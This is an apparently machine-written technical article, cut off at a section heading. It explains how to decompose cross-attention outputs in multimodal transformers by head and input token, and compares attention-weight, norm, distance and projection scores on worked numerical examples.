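# Tracing information flow through cross-attention in multimodal transformers

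## Cross-attention and where multimodal models use it

Cross-attention is the operation in a transformer that lets one stream of data take in information from another. In a multimodal model, which handles more than one kind of data, it is often the only operation that connects the text to the image, or a speech recogniser's written output to the sound. Tracing information flow through cross-attention means working out which parts of the image, recording or prompt produced a particular output, and through which attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer). A model that answers "cat" to a question about a photograph may have used the pixels that show the cat, a food bowl in the corner, or nothing in the image at all, because "cat" was the most likely word even without it.

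*Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviews studies published between January 2020 and January 2024. It notes that most attempts at explanation have dealt with self-attention, in which a stream attends to itself, and that cross-attention layers remain difficult to interpret. However, the arithmetic inside a cross-attention layer is simple enough to do by hand.

### One text position, three image patches

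A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and usually square patches in an image. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) gives 16 by 16 pixels as an example patch size. An image encoder flattens each patch, maps it to a vector and refines the vectors through its own layers. Each token position, in text or image, then carries one vector. Interpretability researchers call this vector the residual stream because each layer adds its output to it instead of replacing it. After the last layer, a language model compares the vector at the current position with a learned direction for each word in its vocabulary. This gives each word a score, called a logit, and the model turns the logits into probabilities for the next word.

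Suppose a photograph shows a cat on a mat in front of a wall, and suppose it has only three patches, one for each. The question is "What animal is this?", and the text position of interest is the last one, where the model has to produce its answer. Call its residual stream vector $h$ and the patch vectors $y_1, y_2, y_3$. A single attention head has four learned matrices. The first turns the text vector into a query, $q = hW_Q$. Two others turn each patch vector into a key, $k_j = y_jW_K$, and a value, $v_j = y_jW_V$. The head then computes

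$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad o = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_j v_j\Big) W_O ,$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The left-hand formula is a softmax: it takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, so that the attention weights $\alpha_j$ are positive and sum to 1. Queries and keys therefore settle how much the text position takes from each patch, and the values settle what it takes. The fourth matrix, $W_O$, is the output projection. It maps the head's result back to the width of the residual stream, to which the layer adds it.

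With a query of (1.41, 0) and $d_h = 2$, the three patches might come out like this:

| Patch | Key | Scaled score | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | (1.79, 0.5) | 1.79 | 0.6 | (0.1, 0.1) |
| Cat | (1.10, −0.3) | 1.10 | 0.3 | (1, −1) |
| Mat | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.1 | (0.5, 1) |

The exponentials of the scores are roughly 6, 3 and 1, so dividing by their sum gives weights of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted sum of the values is (0.41, −0.14). If the output projection doubles the first entry and leaves the second unchanged, the head's output is (0.82, −0.14). Adding this to a residual stream of (0.5, 0.5) gives (1.32, 0.36). Suppose the first entry is the logit of "cat" and the second is the logit of "dog". The two words were tied at 0.5 before the head added information from the image, and "cat" leads by 0.96 afterwards.

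Real models have thousands of entries where this example has two. They also have further layers and a normalisation step between the addition and the logits, which cause much of the difficulty of tracing. A layer also adds together the outputs of many heads, so its whole output is a sum over heads and patches.

The attention formula does not depend on the source being an image. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) uses the same formula for self-attention and cross-attention. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same input, while in cross-attention the keys and values come from a different modality from the queries.

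### Which stream reads which

The stream that supplies the queries is the one that reads, and the designs differ mainly in which stream that is.

LXMERT, a 2019 model for answering questions about pictures, first processes the words and the image regions in separate encoders. In a joint encoder, the words then attend to the regions and the regions attend to the words, an arrangement known as co-attention. Chefer and colleagues therefore keep two attention maps for such a model, one for each direction. They also need an extra rule because the image vectors already contain information from the text after the first exchange, so a word's influence on a region in one layer can return to that word in the next.

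In BLIP, a model for captioning images and matching them with text, cross-attention carries information from the image to the text but not back. *Vision Language Models* (2025), a survey of some 26,000 papers, lists cross-attention in BLIP's encoder and decoder as its fusion method. In the image-grounded text encoder, the caption's words attend first to one another through self-attention and then to the image patches through cross-attention. This encoder doesn't generate text. A small classifier on top of it scores whether the caption and image match, so a trace through the encoder ends at that score, not at a next-word logit.

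Cross-attention runs in the same direction when developers add it to an existing generative language model. DeepMind's Flamingo popularized this design. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention mechanisms, describes Flamingo's added layers as taking queries from the language model's text and keys and values from a frozen vision encoder's features. Llama 3.2 Vision is the best-known successor with public weights. Meta (2024) released it in 11- and 90-billion-parameter sizes and describes the adapter between the image encoder and language model as a series of cross-attention layers.

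*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes a design with one cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer of the language model. The image encoder combines features from five of its intermediate layers with those of its last, so even the vector for a single patch mixes several stages of processing. During training, Meta updated the image encoder and the cross-attention layers but froze the language model's weights to preserve its performance on plain text. The cross-attention layers add about 100 billion parameters to the 405-billion-parameter version. Image information reaches the language model only through these layers, so an experimenter who blocks all of them (attention knockout) keeps the text from receiving any image information.

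The average training image gave the cross-attention layers 2,308 tokens to read, while its text had 192 tokens. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports between 1,601 and 6,404 visual tokens in the 11-billion-parameter model, depending on the image's resolution. Llama's attention layers let groups of heads share keys and values to save memory. This complicates tracing individual heads, because two heads in a group differ only in their queries and output projections.

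Speech recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper use the older encoder-decoder design from machine translation. An encoder turns the recording into a series of vectors, each of which initially represents a short slice of sound. A decoder then writes the transcript word by word, and each of its layers uses cross-attention to add information from those vectors to its representation of the text written so far. As in all models of this type, the encoder's output stays fixed during decoding, so no information flows from the text back to the audio representation.

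Text-to-image generators reverse the direction, so that image positions attend to text. Stable Diffusion starts from noise and removes it over many steps, working on a compressed grid that it later decodes into an image. The grid positions supply the queries, and the prompt tokens supply the keys and values. *EVLF* (2026) uses the same arrangement in a module that combines image and text before generation begins, with $Q = \tilde{z}W_Q$ computed from the image tokens and $K = \tilde{e}W_K$ and $V = \tilde{e}W_V$ from the text. PixArt replaces Stable Diffusion's convolutional network with a transformer but keeps the direction. In both Stable Diffusion and PixArt, every cross-attention layer has access to the whole prompt at each denoising step, and a trace has to end at a location in the image, since there is no next word to score. Stable Diffusion 3, however, replaced the separate cross-attention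 layers with joint attention over prompt and image.

### One sequence and one softmax

LLaVA and Qwen-VL have no cross-attention layers inside the language model. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) classes them as early fusion, meaning that a separate encoder processes the image and the modalities are combined before the language model's layers. LLaVA's adapter maps each patch vector to the width of a word vector, and the model places the results in its input alongside the words. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) calls them soft prompts because they take the place of words in the input but correspond to no entry in the vocabulary. Similarly, the speech adapter in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* maps each 80 milliseconds of audio to a vector the size of a word embedding, so Llama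 3 uses cross-attention for images and token insertion for speech.

Ordinary self-attention then does all the work. For a text position that follows the image, the output of one head is

$$o = \sum_{j \in \text{image}} \alpha_j v_j W_O \; + \sum_{j \in \text{text}} \alpha_j v_j W_O .$$

The first sum has the same form as the cross-attention output above, so we can compute the same quantities for the image part of a self-attention layer as for the three patches in a cross-attention layer. In practice, information also usually flows in the same direction, from the image to the question, because tokens in these language models cannot attend to later tokens. Image tokens that precede the question therefore cannot attend to it.

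The weights do not mean the same thing, though, because the softmax runs over the image alone in a cross-attention layer and over image and text together in LLaVA. If the three patches from the earlier example, with exponentials of 6, 3 and 1, share a sequence with the question, and the exponentials for the text tokens add up to 30, the denominator rises from 10 to 40 and the patches get weights of 0.15, 0.075 and 0.025. Their proportions have not changed, but the image now receives a quarter of the weight instead of all of it. The total weight on the image is therefore informative in LLaVA, where it can fall towards zero when the image is irrelevant to the text position, but not in Llama 3.2 Vision, where it is 1 by construction.

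*Prompt-Aware Adapter* (2024) considers this a defect of cross-attention, because each word's weights must add up to 1 and so even "the" and "is" have to correspond to some region of the image. This overstates the problem, since a patch with a small value vector adds little to the output even when its weight is large. In the example, the wall takes 0.6 of the weight, but the head's output would still be (0.70, −0.20) without it. Flamingo can also reduce the output of each inserted layer by multiplying it by a learned gate, but the gate is a single number per layer, so it scales the output for "the" and "cat" equally. It is safer to conclude that a cross-attention weight shows how a head divides its attention among the patches, not whether the information it takes from them matters.

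*CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of the two mechanisms from the French laboratory Kyutai, points out a second difference. Token insertion sends image tokens through every attention and feed-forward layer of the language model, and these layers update them. Standard cross-attention leaves the image tokens as the image encoder produced them and only applies new key and value projections at each layer. A patch token deep inside Qwen-VL has therefore had many more chances to absorb information from its neighbours than the same patch in Llama 3.2 Vision, although the image encoder has already mixed some information between patches in both models.

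### Which designs current models use

Token insertion has become the norm for models that read images and write text. Böhle and colleagues write that most recent state-of-the-art models have moved away from cross-attention, citing Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 among others. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) compared three widely used models. Llama 3.2 takes its image vectors as keys and values, whereas LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 take them as extra tokens in the prompt. Meta has since switched to token insertion. According to its *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Llama 4 feeds text and vision tokens into a single backbone and is trained on both together from the start. All of these models have public weights, and outside researchers can trace only such models in this way.

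The survey *Vision Language Models* found that the share of papers using cross-attention was stable or rising slightly, by half a percentage point. The main reason for its continued use is efficiency, because the alternative, token insertion, holds more image tokens in memory with every new picture or video frame. In a simulated live-captioning test, Böhle and colleagues' cross-attention model processed 6.8 frames per second, compared with 1.2 for token insertion, and used about a fifth of the memory.

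Researchers disagree about what this sacrifices. Lee and colleagues say cross-attention models perform better, but the later and better-controlled Kyutai comparison does not support that as a general claim. When the Kyutai team trained both designs on the same data, starting from the same text model, cross-attention scored 1.5 percent worse on average, with the clearest losses on charts and infographics. When they added cross-attention layers to a frozen Qwen2.5-VL, its score on questions about infographics fell from 75.1 to 57.4.

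Some newer designs combine features of both approaches. In one Kyutai variant, a text token reads the latest image and the text after it in a single softmax, so the two modalities compete for attention as they do in LLaVA, even though the layer is called cross-attention. In Kyutai's video models, each text token reads only the most recent frame, and information from earlier frames has to pass through marker tokens in the text. A trace of only what the answer position reads from the image would miss those earlier frames. Vo adds that many modern systems insert image tokens and also use cross-attention in some layers. The architecture's name doesn't show which tokens share a softmax in such a model, so one has to check each layer.

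## Splitting a layer's output by head and input token

The cat photograph example used only one attention head, so splitting the head's output by patch took just a few multiplications. A real cross-attention layer has many heads, and the usual code joins their results into one long vector before applying the output projection. The code therefore never stores what a single patch adds through a single head as a separate value. An analyst can still recover it exactly, because everything after the softmax is multiplication by fixed matrices and addition.

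Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote attention in this form for BERT, a language model built on self-attention, and for a German-to-English translation model with cross-attention. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, used the same step to analyze small language models. The step is one line of algebra, and they remark that few of their mathematical observations are new.

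### From joined heads to separate terms

Let the layer have $H$ heads, and let $i$ index the receiving tokens (here text positions) and $j$ the source tokens (here image patches). Text vectors have width $d$ and image vectors have width $d_s$, which may differ from $d$. All vectors are row vectors.

| Quantity | Symbol | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Source token's vector | $y_j$ | $1 \times d_s$ |
| Value projection of head $h$ | $W_V^h$ | $d_s \times d_h$ |
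| Attention weight | $\alpha_{ij}^h$ | one number |
| Result of head $h$ before output projection | $z_i^h$ | $1 \times d_h$ |
| Results of all heads, joined | $[z_i^1, \dots, z_i^H]$ | $1 \times Hd_h$ |
| Full output projection | $W_O$ | $Hd_h \times d$ |
| Rows of $W_O$ that belong to head $h$ | $W_O^h$ | $d_h \times d$ |

Each head first takes a weighted sum of its values, $z_i^h = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^h\, y_j W_V^h$. The layer joins these results end to end and multiplies the long vector by $W_O$. The first $d_h$ entries of the long vector come from head 1, and they only ever meet the first $d_h$ rows of $W_O$. The next $d_h$ entries come from head 2 and meet the next $d_h$ rows, and so on. So we can cut $W_O$ into $H$ blocks, one above the other, and multiply each head's result by its own block:

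$$o_i = [z_i^1, \dots, z_i^H]\, W_O = \sum_{h=1}^{H} z_i^h W_O^h .$$

It may look as if joining the heads and multiplying by one large matrix would mix the tokens irretrievably. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, take up this worry and answer it with the same block argument, for an attention layer in which the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. Once each head has its own block, the block can move inside the sum over tokens:

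$$o_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}^h \, \underbrace{y_j W_V^h W_O^h}_{u_j^h} .$$

The vector $u_j^h$ is the value of source token $j$ in head $h$ after the output projection, so it is already in the coordinates of the text stream. Multiplying it by the attention weight gives the contribution vector $c_{ij}^h = \alpha_{ij}^h u_j^h$, which is what source token $j$ adds to receiving token $i$ through head $h$. This formula is exact. Some textbook versions look simpler. For instance, Vo writes text-to-image cross-attention as a weighted sum of value-projected image tokens, with no head index or output projection, which is equivalent to a single head whose value and output matrices have already been multiplied together.

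Because the terms add up, an analyst can group them to suit the question. Adding over source tokens gives each head's output, which *Multiformer* (Sant, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) uses to compare the four heads in each encoder layer of a speech translation model. Adding over heads gives the total for each token. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser grouping for models such as LLaVA, splitting each head's output only into an image part and a text part.

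Each contribution in the sum can be split further. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) studies a version of CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a common vector space, in which a single attention layer pools a convolutional network's output into one image vector. The paper splits each contribution by the entries of the source vector, each of which is the activation of one neuron. This split is just as exact in a transformer's residual stream, but usually less useful. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with the matrices that act on it, would not change the model's behaviour, so there is little reason to expect a single entry to stand for anything.

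### A dog on grass, with two heads

The next example has two heads. A photograph of a dog on grass is split into three source tokens, A for the dog, B for the grass and C for the background, and one text position attends to them through both heads. To keep the arithmetic short, each value is a single number ($d_h = 1$) and the text stream has two entries ($d = 2$). Each head's output block is therefore a single row, (1, 0) for head 1 and (−0.5, 1) for head 2, and the full output projection is the 2 by 2 matrix with these rows.

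| Source token | Head 1: weight × value | Head 2: weight × value | Contribution through head 1 | Contribution through head 2 | Token total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (dog) | 0.2 × 4 | 0.5 × 1 | (0.8, 0) | (−0.25, 0.5) | (0.55, 0.5) |
| B (grass) | 0.1 × 1 | 0.4 × 2 | (0.1, 0) | (−0.4, 0.8) | (−0.3, 0.8) |
| C | 0.7 × 0.1 | 0.1 × 0 | (0.07, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.07, 0) |
| Sum | | | (0.97, 0) | (−0.65, 1.3) | (0.32, 1.3) |

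The model's own code would instead compute 0.97 for head 1 and 1.3 for head 2, join them into (0.97, 1.3) and multiply by the output projection. The first entry of the result is 0.97 × 1 + 1.3 × (−0.5) = 0.32 and the second is 0.97 × 0 + 1.3 × 1 = 1.3, as in the bottom right of the table.

Like the wall in the cat photograph, the background gets most of head 1's attention weight but supplies little of its output, only 0.07 of 0.97. The heads also partly cancel each other. The dog raises the first entry by 0.8 through head 1 and lowers it by 0.25 through head 2. The layer's output shows only the net value of 0.32 in that entry, not the 0.97 added and the 0.65 subtracted. Turning these vectors into a single score per token requires a separate choice between measuring length and measuring direction.

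The cancellation also calls for caution in interpreting the rows and columns of such a table. A different pair of heads that wrote (0.32, 0) and (0, 1.3) would leave the layer's output unchanged. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies this problem in transformers trained on artificial sequences, where several hidden factors evolve independently and the correct computation is known in advance. The factors occupied separate directions in the residual stream, but the attention circuits that updated them did not have to be separate, because the task constrains only the total across heads. A per-head figure therefore accurately describes the arithmetic in this particular model, but it does not show that the head has a separate function.

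### Where a head reads and what it writes

The four matrices of a head come in two pairs. The query and key matrices appear only in the attention score,

$$s_{ij}^h = \frac{h_i \, W_Q^h (W_K^h)^\top y_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}},$$

where $h_i$ is the text position's vector, and the softmax over $j$ turns these scores into weights. The value and output matrices appear only in $u_j^h = y_j W_V^h W_O^h$. Elhage and colleagues call the two pairs the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The query-key part determines which source tokens the head reads, and the value-output part determines what it writes once it reads them. (They use column vectors, so their products run in the opposite order, as $W_O W_V$.)

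"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses a thought experiment to justify treating a head's attention weights separately from its value-output part. Suppose we run the model once, save every attention weight, and then run it again using the saved weights instead of computing new ones. In the small attention-only models the paper studies, simplified by leaving out normalisation, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. With the weights fixed, the value-output part is the only part of each head that is still computed.

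The split is cleaner in cross-attention than in a language model, because the output-projected value depends only on the image, while the score depends on both the text and the image. For a given photograph, each head therefore has a fixed set of vectors, one per patch, and every text position in that layer draws on the same set. If a head adds different vectors at two words, the difference comes entirely from the attention weights. In the example, head 1 can add (4, 0) from the dog, (1, 0) from the grass, (0.1, 0) from the background, or any weighted average of the three. Changing the question changes only the weights, so the second entry of head 1's output is always 0 for this photograph.

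In Whisper, an analyst can compute each layer's output-projected values once per recording and reuse them for every word of the transcript. In LLaVA, each layer's output-projected values for the image tokens are also the same for any question, as long as the image comes before the question.

The value-output part also limits how much a head can pass on. Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 as common head sizes, whereas the residual stream of a large model has thousands of entries. If a patch vector has 4,096 entries, a head of size 128 keeps at most 128 independent directions from it, and the rest has no effect on what the head writes. Two patches with quite different image-encoder outputs can therefore have the same output-projected value in one head and different ones in another. In such a model, the product $W_V^h W_O^h$ would have about 16.8 million entries, while the two factors have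 roughly 1 million in total, so it is better to multiply by the two matrices in turn than to form the product.

### Biases

Many implementations add a learned constant vector, or bias, after some of the projections. Biases on the queries and keys only affect the weights, so they leave the sum as it is. A bias $b_V^h$ on the values adds the same vector to the value of every source token, and since a head's weights sum to 1, it adds a constant to the head's output:

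$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^h \,(y_jW_V^h + b_V^h)\, W_O^h = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^h\, y_j W_V^h W_O^h + b_V^h W_O^h .$$

The output projection may also have a bias $b_O$, which the layer adds once, after summing the heads. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) combines this bias and the heads' value biases into one constant for the layer, $b_O + \sum_h b_V^h W_O^h$. With this constant included, the terms sum exactly to the layer's output. Omitting it leaves the sum short by the same vector at every text position.

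Dividing the constant among tokens is a matter of convention, and published methods differ. Kobayashi and colleagues leave the value bias inside each token's term. Jeanneret and colleagues divide the output bias equally among the patches. Modarressi and colleagues divide the whole constant in proportion to the absolute dot product between the constant and each token's term, so tokens with large terms along the direction of the bias get more of it.

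Whether the value bias is included in the token terms or kept separate can change how the tokens rank. Suppose head 1 in the dog example had a value bias of 0.5, making its values 4.5, 1.5 and 0.6. The bias would add 0.5 to the head's output whatever the attention weights were, raising it from (0.97, 0) to (1.47, 0) in this case. If the bias is included in the token terms, the dog contributes 0.9, the grass 0.15 and the background 0.42, so the background overtakes the grass purely because its attention weight is high. If the bias is a separate term, the contributions remain 0.8, 0.1 and 0.07, plus a constant of 0.5. That constant would be the same for any photograph, so a separate term is the better default for measuring what the model took from this one.

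The biases may matter little in practice. Modarressi and colleagues tested their method on four text classification datasets by masking the words it rated highest and measuring how far the prediction fell. Including the biases changed the score by at most 0.016, on scores of about 0.45 to 0.7, and the version without biases did slightly better on three of the four datasets. These results are only weak evidence about a single cross-attention layer, because they come from text classifiers in which the bias passes through many layers.

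In models that use a joint softmax over image and text tokens, such as LLaVA, the weights on the image tokens sum to less than 1, so the image part of a head's output includes the value bias multiplied by the image's share of the attention. The image part can therefore grow when the head attends more to the image, even if all the patches are blank.

### Normalisation

Transformers rescale their vectors to keep them from growing or shrinking too much. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Its effect on the sum over heads and input tokens depends on where in the layer it is applied.

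Most recent models apply normalisation before the attention layer, and the layer then adds its output to the residual stream unnormalised. The sum stays exact as long as $y_j$ is the vector that enters the value projection. *TraceCLIP* (2026), which splits the attention layers of CLIP's image encoder by patch and head, therefore normalises each patch vector before multiplying it by the value and output matrices. Some models also normalise the queries or keys, but this changes only the attention weights, as do position encodings that act on queries and keys.

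Older designs such as BERT normalise after the attention layer has added its output to the residual stream. This looks fatal to any split by token, since the standard deviation depends on all the terms together. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, get round it by recording the standard deviation $\sigma$ from the actual run and treating it as a number. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned scale are both linear, so one matrix $L$ covers them. With $\beta$ for the learned shift, and biases in the attention layer left aside,

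$$\text{LN}\Big(h_i + \sum_{h,j} c_{ij}^h\Big) = \frac{1}{\sigma} h_i L + \sum_{h,j} \frac{1}{\sigma} c_{ij}^h L + \beta .$$

In self-attention, the receiving text token is also one of the source tokens, so Ferrando and colleagues add its vector $h_i$ to that token's term. In cross-attention, the receiving text token is not a source token, so $h_i$ needs a separate term.

Suppose the text vector in the dog example is (0.5, 0.5), and leave out the learned scale and shift. Adding the layer's output gives (0.82, 1.8), which has a mean of 1.31 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.49. Normalisation turns this into (−1, 1). The dog's share is (0.05, −0.05), the grass's is (−1.12, 1.12), the background's is (0.07, −0.07), and the text vector's is (0, 0). These shares add up to exactly (−1, 1). The dog's total of (0.55, 0.5) almost disappears because its two entries are nearly equal and normalisation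 subtracts their mean. The effect is extreme with only two entries, but it shows why a contribution measured before normalisation may look quite different afterwards. The split is exact only for the recorded $\sigma$. A different set of patches would produce a different $\sigma$ and rescale the shares, including those of patches that stayed the same.

### Gates and shared keys and values

Flamingo's learned gate is a single number per layer, so multiplying every contribution vector by it keeps the sum exact. A gate of 0.5 would halve every entry in the table for the dog example and make the output (0.16, 0.65). The gate does not change the proportions within a layer, but it strongly affects comparisons between layers, and a trace that omits the gates will overstate layers whose gates are near zero.

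Cheng and colleagues use finer gates, placing two on each head just before the output projection, one for the head's image part and one for its text part. They set the gate values themselves instead of having the model learn them. Setting every gate to 1 reproduces the original model, and setting one to 0 switches off its part. The gates act after the softmax, so closing one does not change the attention weights in the same layer. If a model computes its gates from the input instead of storing them as fixed numbers, the sum is still exact for the gate values recorded on that run, but those values, like the attention weights, need their own explanation.

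When heads share keys and values, as in Llama, the formula does not change, because each head still has its own block of $W_O$. However, each query head must be matched with the correct values. *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* (2026) works with models that have 32 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, and copies each set four times in a row to match. Query heads 1 to 4 then use the first set, heads 5 to 8 the second, and so on. Repeating the whole list of eight sets four times instead would pair most heads with the wrong values without causing an error message.

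### Extracting the terms and checking them

For one layer and one text position, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the model on the image and question, and record the vectors that enter the value projection, the attention weights after the softmax, and the output of the output projection, before any gate and before the addition to the residual stream.
2. Compute each head's values from the recorded vectors, without the bias, and repeat them where heads share them.
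3. Cut the output projection into one block per head and multiply each head's values by its block. This gives the output-projected values.
4. Multiply each one by its attention weight to get the contribution vectors.
5. Add them over all heads and source tokens, add the constant from the biases, and compare the result with the recorded output.
6. Only after the comparison succeeds, apply the gate or a later normalisation, and select the tokens of interest.

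The attention weights are often the hardest item to get. Fast attention code usually computes them in small pieces and discards them, so you have to use a slower implementation or recompute them from the queries and keys. Most traces need the weights only for the last text position. The assembly-instruction study extracts only these, so its memory use per layer grows linearly rather than quadratically with input length, and it can analyse inputs of up to 11,000 tokens.

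The output projection can also be awkward to split by head, because some libraries store a matrix and others store its transpose, so a head's block may be rows in one library and columns in another. *Counting Circuits* (2026), a study of how vision-language models count objects, avoids splitting the matrix. It sets every entry of the joined vector to zero except those of one head, then multiplies by the full output projection, which gives the same result as using the head's block. Replacing that head's entries with a single token's weighted value gives that token's term.

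The fourth step can run out of memory. With Llama 3.2 Vision, there are at least 1,601 image tokens, 32 heads and a stream of width 4,096, so one text position in one layer has at least 51,232 contribution vectors, or about 210 million numbers. Summing over heads as the vectors are computed reduces this to 1,601 vectors, or 6.6 million numbers, but hides any cancellation between heads.

In the fifth step, the sum and the recorded vector should differ only by rounding error. With 32-bit numbers, the difference should be a tiny fraction of the output's length. Large models usually run in a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits, where rounding can produce a difference of about one percent. Repeating the calculation in 32 bits will show whether rounding was the cause. If the difference is larger, its pattern can help identify the mistake. A difference that is the same vector at every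 text position suggests a missing bias, while a sum that is a fixed multiple of the recorded vector suggests that the vector was recorded after the gate. Differences that vary from position to position more often come from heads in the wrong order, or from source vectors recorded before normalisation instead of after it.

For a model such as LLaVA, the comparison has to include the text tokens. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines each head's value matrix with one row for each image token and each text token. The image rows alone will not reproduce the layer's output, and the difference is exactly the text tokens' contribution.

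### The attention weights remain unexplained

Passing this check shows that the terms are correct for this run. The main limit of the method is that it does not explain why the attention weights have the values they do, because the formula takes the weight in each contribution vector as given.

Suppose the user keeps the photograph but asks what the dog is standing on, and the weights of head 1 change from 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The three values are still 4, 1 and 0.1 because the image has not changed. The contributions become (0.4, 0) from the dog, (0.8, 0) from the grass and (0.01, 0) from the background, so the head now writes (1.21, 0). The new question caused the entire change, but the sum divides the whole output among the patches and has no term for the question.

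Elhage and colleagues describe a case of the same kind in text models. An "induction head" finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever followed it, so that after "Mr Dursley ... Mr" it raises the score of "Dursley". It can find the right place only because a head in the layer below has marked each token with the identity of the one before it. The induction head uses this mark through its keys. A sum over output-projected values would attribute the output to the copied token and assign nothing to the earlier head that made the copying possible. Elhage and colleagues write that one would totally misunderstand the earlier head's role without accounting for this effect.

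The weights also depend on one another because they come from a single softmax. Changing the background token's key changes the dog token's weight, even if the dog token stays the same. Cheng and colleagues raise this objection to measures of how much a model attends to the image, since the image's share can grow merely because the text tokens have lower scores. Subtracting a token's contribution vector also does not predict the head's output without that token, because the remaining weights would grow to sum to one.

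## Scoring input tokens within one layer

Summing over heads gives one contribution vector for each patch of the dog photograph. To rank the patches or shade them in a heat map, an analyst must turn each vector into a single number. Researchers commonly do this in four ways, which give different results even for a layer with two heads and three tokens.

Let $c_j$ be the sum over heads of what source token $j$ adds to one text position, and let $o = \sum_j c_j$ be the layer's output at that position without the constant from the biases. In the dog example, $o$ is (0.32, 1.3).

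| Score | Formula | A (dog) | B (grass) | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attention weight | $\frac{1}{H}\sum_h \alpha_j^h$ | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Norm | $\lVert c_j \rVert$ | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Distance to output | $\lVert o - c_j \rVert_1$ | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.55 |
| Projection share | $c_j \cdot o \,/\, \lVert o \rVert^2$ | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

A smaller distance means a larger contribution, so the background ranks first by attention weight and last by the other three scores. It gets 40 percent of the average weight but accounts for about 1 percent of the output. Those three scores don't fully agree either, since distance ranks the dog above the grass, while norm and projection do the reverse.

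### What each score measures

The attention weight is the easiest score to obtain because the model already computes it. Using it to measure what each token adds assumes that all output-projected values have about the same length and point in roughly the direction of the layer's output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, tested both assumptions in Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, and found that neither holds. The cosine between an output-projected value and the layer's output, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, averaged only 0.012.

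Scoring each token by the norm, or length, of its contribution vector removes the need for the first assumption. Kobayashi and colleagues introduced this score in 2020. Within one head, it equals the attention weight times the length of the output-projected value, so a heavily attended token with a short value scores low. But a length is never negative, so the norm can't show whether a token adds to the output or works against it. Suppose three patches contribute (3, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, 0), which gives an output of (1, 0). Their norms, 3, 1 and 1, add up to five times the length of the output and don't show that the second and third patches cancel most of the first.

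Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà proposed the distance score in their 2022 paper on context mixing. They reasoned that a contribution close to the output explains most of it. To score a contribution, they add up the absolute differences between its entries and the output's, and subtract this distance from the sum of the output's absolute entries. They then replace negative results with zero and divide each result by the total for all contributions. In the dog example this gives 0.51 for the dog, 0.43 for the grass and 0.06 for the background. The ranking depends on how distance is measured, since the grass would be slightly closer to the output than the dog by ordinary straight-line distance (0.80 against 0.83).

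Cunningham and Muça Cirone object that distance does not distinguish a token that reinforces the output from one that opposes it. For example, among the three patches above, (3, 0) and (−1, 0) are both 2 away from the output, (1, 0). Because this distance is more than the output's length of 1, all three patches would score zero.

The projection share, which Cunningham and Muça Cirone call a contribution weight, measures how far each contribution extends along the direction of the output. It can be negative, and the shares always sum to 1 because the contributions sum to the output. For the three patches, the shares are 3, −1 and −1. For a single token in a single head, the share is a product of three factors:

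$$\frac{\alpha_j\, u_j \cdot o}{\lVert o \rVert^2} = \alpha_j \times \frac{\lVert u_j \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \times \cos(u_j, o).$$

For the dog in head 1, this is 0.2 × (4 / 1.34) × 0.24, or 0.14. The attention weight uses only the first factor, and the norm effectively uses the first two.

Projection ignores any part of a contribution at right angles to the output. Those parts always add up to zero across tokens, so the score discards only what other tokens cancel within the layer. But the shares become enormous when the contributions nearly cancel. For example, changing the third patch from (−1, 0) to (−1.9, 0) would shrink the output to (0.1, 0) and produce shares of 30, −10 and −19. The shares also start to follow the attention weights again if all patches have a large component in common, because the output then points mostly along that component. This is one reason to subtract each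 modality's mean first.

The direction of the layer's output may also have little to do with the answer. The grass lowers the first entry of the text vector by 0.3, while the layer as a whole raises it by 0.32. The grass still gets the largest projection share because the second entry dominates the output. If the first entry were the logit of the correct word, a score based on that logit would rank the grass last.

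### Combining heads

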